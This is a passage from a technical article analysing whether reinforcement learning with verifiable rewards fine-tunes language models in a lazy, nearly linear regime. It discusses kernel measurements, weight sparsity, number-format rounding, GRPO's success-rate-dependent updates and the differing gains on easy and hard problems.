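A KL of 0.06 means that the tokens the tuned model chooses are, on a geometric average, about 6 per cent less likely under the linearised version. The supervised figures are so large that the linearised versions are useless. These models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and a version that gave every token the same probability would have a KL of at most ln 150,000 ≈ 11.9. Supervised fine-tuning can also be nearly lazy, especially with a penalty like the one Rahimi Afzal and colleagues used, so these two models do not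 represent every supervised run.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the kernel directly, in the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 samples. After reinforcement learning, the relative changes in the kernel's entries clustered tightly around zero, while after supervised fine-tuning they were much larger and more spread out. The hidden states also changed less under reinforcement learning, with smaller rotations of their main directions and smaller changes in their singular values.

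The kernel comparison is the most direct evidence that RLVR is lazy, but like the cosine similarity in the previous section, it can miss large relative changes in components with small eigenvalues.

### What a good fit leaves open

The linearised models in the table used weights found by ordinary training. The test shows that the outputs are nearly linear along the straight line between the old and new weights, but not that training the linearised model would lead to those weights.

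The balanced two-weight component from the deep linear network shows how far these can differ. Suppose w starts at 0.01, with a kernel eigenvalue of 0.02, and we train it towards 1 but stop at 0.06, when the eigenvalue has grown sixfold. Inserting the final weights into the linearised model gives an output of 0.039, while training the linearised model for the same time gives only 0.028.

If this output were the difference between two tokens' logits, the KL between the trained model and the linearised version would be about 0.00006, far smaller than any in the table. This is mainly because training barely changed the outputs, so even the KL between the trained and untrained models would be only 0.0003.

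The figures in the table therefore need a baseline, the KL between each tuned model and the model it started from. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this baseline. If it were 0.07 for DeepScaleR, a linearised version with a KL of 0.06 would capture almost none of what training did. With a baseline of 1, the same linearised version would capture most of it.

Reinforcement learning usually moves the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured the distance moved as a percentage of the weights' norm. It was 0.06 to 0.15 per cent for five models that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, 15 to 16 per cent for supervised stages in the same model family, and 12 per cent for the supervised model R1-Distill.

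Along a given direction, the error in the linearised logits grows as the square of the distance the weights move, so the KL it causes grows as the fourth power. The KL from the starting model grows only as the square. Moving a hundredth as far would therefore make the linearisation error, measured in KL, 10,000 times smaller relative to the change in the outputs. But directions differ in how much they change the outputs. Shiromani found that an RLVR update changes them several hundred times as much as a random update of the same size, while a supervised fine-tuning update changes them about five times as much.

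Short distances may therefore explain much of the contrast in the table. If so, the RLVR runs would still be lazy, but they would be lazy because they did not go far, and a longer run could stop being lazy.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, avoided the baseline problem by comparing two parts of the change in one layer's output: a first-order part, from changes in the weights or the inputs alone, and a second-order part, from the product of the two changes. The second-order part was uniformly small compared with the first-order part. This is good evidence that the layer's response was nearly linear, but it covers only a representative layer and leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers.

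### Why many weights do not change

Another common argument for laziness is that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of weights did not change under several kinds of reinforcement learning and preference tuning, compared with 6 to 15 per cent under supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the layers, and the updates to the weight matrices had almost full rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates.

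Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. Their best evidence is that supervised training can be sparse too. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2 per cent of its weights stayed the same, whereas preference tuning on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged.

Number formats also contribute. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the values nearest to 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart. At a learning rate of one in a million, a typical Adam step moves a weight by about 0.000001. If the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, these steps can add up, and a stored value of 0.05 changes after about 120 steps in the same direction. Without that copy, rounding erases each step. Shiromani found that training without one froze 36 to 99 per cent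 of the weights, even in supervised fine-tuning.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that training really does favor certain weights, and that rounding makes this more visible. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which means many of the unchanged weights must have had nonzero gradients. But five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one block, the overlap between two runs was about 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

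Their explanation has three parts. Each step can change the model's probabilities only slightly, because the model learns from its own answers. The structure of the pretrained weights steers this small step away from "principal" weights, those with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. Rounding hides the smallest of the remaining changes. Consistent with this, RLVR changed principal weights less often than expected by chance. Training only the non-principal and low-magnitude weights, about 70 per cent of the total, closely tracked full training, while training only the principal weights did worst.

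To test the second part, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights in two layers without changing what the model computed. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that the pretrained weights determine where the updates land. However, such a rotation leaves the tangent kernel exactly as it was, because it rotates all the output gradients together and preserves their inner products. Under plain gradient descent, a completely different set of weights can therefore change while the function-space rule stays the same. (Adam treats each weight separately, so under Adam a rotation can affect the function too.)

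Sparsity and a good linear fit go together in the six models that Nguyen and colleagues compared, once we correct what looks like a copying error. They report that 69.5 per cent of weights were unchanged in Klear-Reasoner-SFT, the model with the worst fit. Zhu and colleagues, whose figures for the other five models match, give 0.6 per cent for this model and 69.5 per cent for the RLVR stage that followed it. If we use 0.6 per cent, the KL falls steadily as the proportion of unchanged weights rises.

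Neither property implies the other. If we train network A from the first section on only its first example, half its weights never move, yet the kernel value for that example triples. In a very wide lazy network, every weight moves but the kernel hardly changes.

### A push that depends on the success rate

Even if RLVR does keep the kernel fixed, training can still shift its emphasis from one problem to another, because each problem's contribution to the update depends on how often the model solves it.

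Let p be the probability that the model solves a problem, and let s = ln(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. The expected reward is p. A small increase δ in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p)δ, so if the kernel value for s is fixed at 1, gradient ascent on the expected reward gives

ds/dt = p(1 − p)

The push is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. It is small at p = 0.99 because there is little left to gain, and small at p = 0.01 because, although there is a lot to gain, the model rarely writes a correct answer for training to reinforce. Supervised training on the correct answer avoids this difficulty. Its push under cross-entropy is 1 − p, which at p = 0.01 is 0.99, a hundred times as large.

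Suppose the model trains on two problems at once. It solves the first 50 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent of the time, and the kernel value between them is zero.

| Time | Success, medium problem | Success, hard problem | Push on medium | Push on hard | Hard problem's share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.250 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 13 | 90% | 1.1% | 0.090 | 0.011 | 11% |
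| 54 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0.021 | 0.021 | 50% |
| 108 | 99% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.250 | 96% |

The reward, the kernel and the function-space rule stay fixed, but almost all the push moves from one problem to the other. The push on the hard problem also grows 25-fold. Under squared error, that growth would have been a sign that the kernel had changed.

GRPO reduces the imbalance by dividing by the reward's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This changes the push from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so the gap narrows from 25-fold to 5-fold.

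The 5-fold figure assumes very large groups of answers. Nguyen and colleagues used 16 answers per problem. With groups of that size, 85 per cent of the groups at p = 0.01 contain no correct answer, so their rewards are all equal and they contribute nothing. If a fraction q of a group's answers is correct, the group's push is √(q(1 − q)). Averaged over groups of 16, the push is 0.037 at p = 0.01 and 0.48 at p = 0.5, a gap of about 13-fold.

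### Rising confidence

The same effect can make a model favour one correct answer over another. Suppose a model gives a problem's two correct answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and answers wrongly the rest of the time. If each answer's logit depends only on its own error, the two logits rise in proportion to 0.6 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.1. The first answer extends its lead because the model samples it more often, even though both earn the same reward.

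In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) studied how such effects spread between contexts. As in the section on pretraining, the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights depends on the inner product of two hidden states. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the hidden states had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. Tomihari proved that if all these inner products are non-negative, the effect of rewarding a sampled token through this part of the kernel is to raise that token's log-probability more than any other token's in every context. Since the model usually samples tokens it already prefers, this could explain why reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied.

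The theorem describes updates from single samples. If every answer earned the same reward, the updates would cancel on average, so a systematic rise in confidence also depends on which answers earn more. The analysis uses the kernel at each training step and does not assume it stays fixed. Tomihari found that the output weights, which help determine the rest of the kernel, approached their final values sooner than the other weights did.

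### Straight lines in training time

Wang and colleagues' main finding concerns a different kind of linearity, in how individual weights and token log-probabilities change over training steps. When they fitted a straight line to each, the typical R², the proportion of the variation that the line explains, was above 0.7 across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the weights in supervised fine-tuning, the typical R² was about 0.4.

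The lines are straight enough to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 ordinary training steps with 100 steps of extrapolation. After 180 ordinary steps, the model matched the accuracy that standard training needed 1,100 steps to reach on a mathematics competition test. Extrapolating too far without further training made the model worse.

A path that is straight in time does not show that the model is linear in its parameters. A linearised model trained on squared error follows exponential curves. The R² threshold of 0.7 also allows considerable curvature. An exponential approach that has covered 95 per cent of the distance to its target has an R² of 0.88, although its speed has fallen 20-fold.

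Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise. A reward for the whole answer gives little information about each token, so rare patterns average out and only frequent ones accumulate. When they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, the median R² for the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but too much noise lowered it again. They also proved that if training is lazy, the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction scaled by √(p/(1 − p)).

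GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, √(p(1 − p)) stays between 0.4 and 0.5, so under a fixed kernel the log-odds of solving a moderately difficult problem rise at a nearly constant speed. The theorem's formula for the push is inaccurate near p = 1. For a single problem that starts at p = 0.5, it gives a push of about 5 at p = 0.99, where the actual push is 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem, whose error term grows with the distance the weights have moved.

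### Gains on easy and hard problems

Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR improves accuracy on easy problems much more than on hard ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. After training, they discarded the problems the model never solved and grouped the rest by its accuracy. They then trained a separate model on each group. Accuracy rose substantially on the easy groups but only a little on the hard groups, even when a model trained on a hard group alone. The gradients were also smaller on the hard groups.

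They attribute this to lazy training. The pretrained features suit the easy problems, and RLVR does not change them enough to suit the hard ones, much as spectral bias delays the learning of components with small eigenvalues. But a low success rate also predicts small gradients and slow progress, even if the kernel suits every problem equally well. To separate the two explanations, one could divide each gradient by the factor expected from the current success rate. Any remaining difference would come from the kernel.

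The sorting also exaggerates the contrast. Nguyen and colleagues measured difficulty after an initial RLVR run, so problems on which the model had improved during that run were more likely to count as easy.

In a more controlled experiment with handwritten digits, they pretrained a classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding each correct classification. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits, and the less its initial kernel was aligned with their labels. This fits the kernel explanation, but uneven pretraining presumably also lowers the initial success rate on rare digits, which would delay learning by itself.

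Small gains on hard problems can still matter if the model gets many attempts. Pass@128 is the probability of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts. For a problem with p = 0.01 it is 72 per cent, and doubling p raises it to 92 per cent. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changes pass@128. After 512 training steps on the hard problems alone, average pass@128 on three mathematics tests changed by between −0.9 and +1.1 percentage points. Training on the easy problems lowered it by 1.8 to 4.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the small gains may be due to chance.

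### When training continues for longer

When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on the hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linearised model fit less well. The trained model solved more and more of the problems it had never solved before RLVR, but it became worse at easy ones, and its overall pass@128 fell. They conclude that prolonged training takes the model out of the lazy regime, which allows it to learn new problems but also makes it forget old ones.

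The worsening fit supports this, but the other two results could also occur with a fixed kernel. In the two-problem example, the hard problem takes 51 units of time to go from 1 to 2 per cent and only 57 more to reach 50 per cent. As with grokking, late success does not by itself show that the model has learned new features.

Forgetting does not show that the kernel has changed either, because it can also happen with a fixed kernel. Suppose the hard problem has a kernel value of 1 with itself and −0.2 with an easy problem that is no longer in the training data. Raising the hard problem's success rate from 1 to 50 per cent increases its log-odds by 4.6, which lowers the easy problem's log-odds by 0.92. If the easy problem's success rate was 90 per cent, it falls to 78 per cent.

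Weight changes in longer runs are consistent with a gradual departure from the lazy regime. Zhu and colleagues found that 38.4 and 36.3 per cent of weights were unchanged in two models trained on a broad mixture of tasks, one of them for more than 3,000 steps. The range was 45.5 to 53.8 per cent for three other RLVR models with the same starting point. But the proportion of unchanged weights does not always keep falling. It levelled off at around 80 per cent in one run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, and was still 86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after about 8,000 steps. Repeating the kernel comparison at several points in such a run would show whether changes in the kernel level off too.
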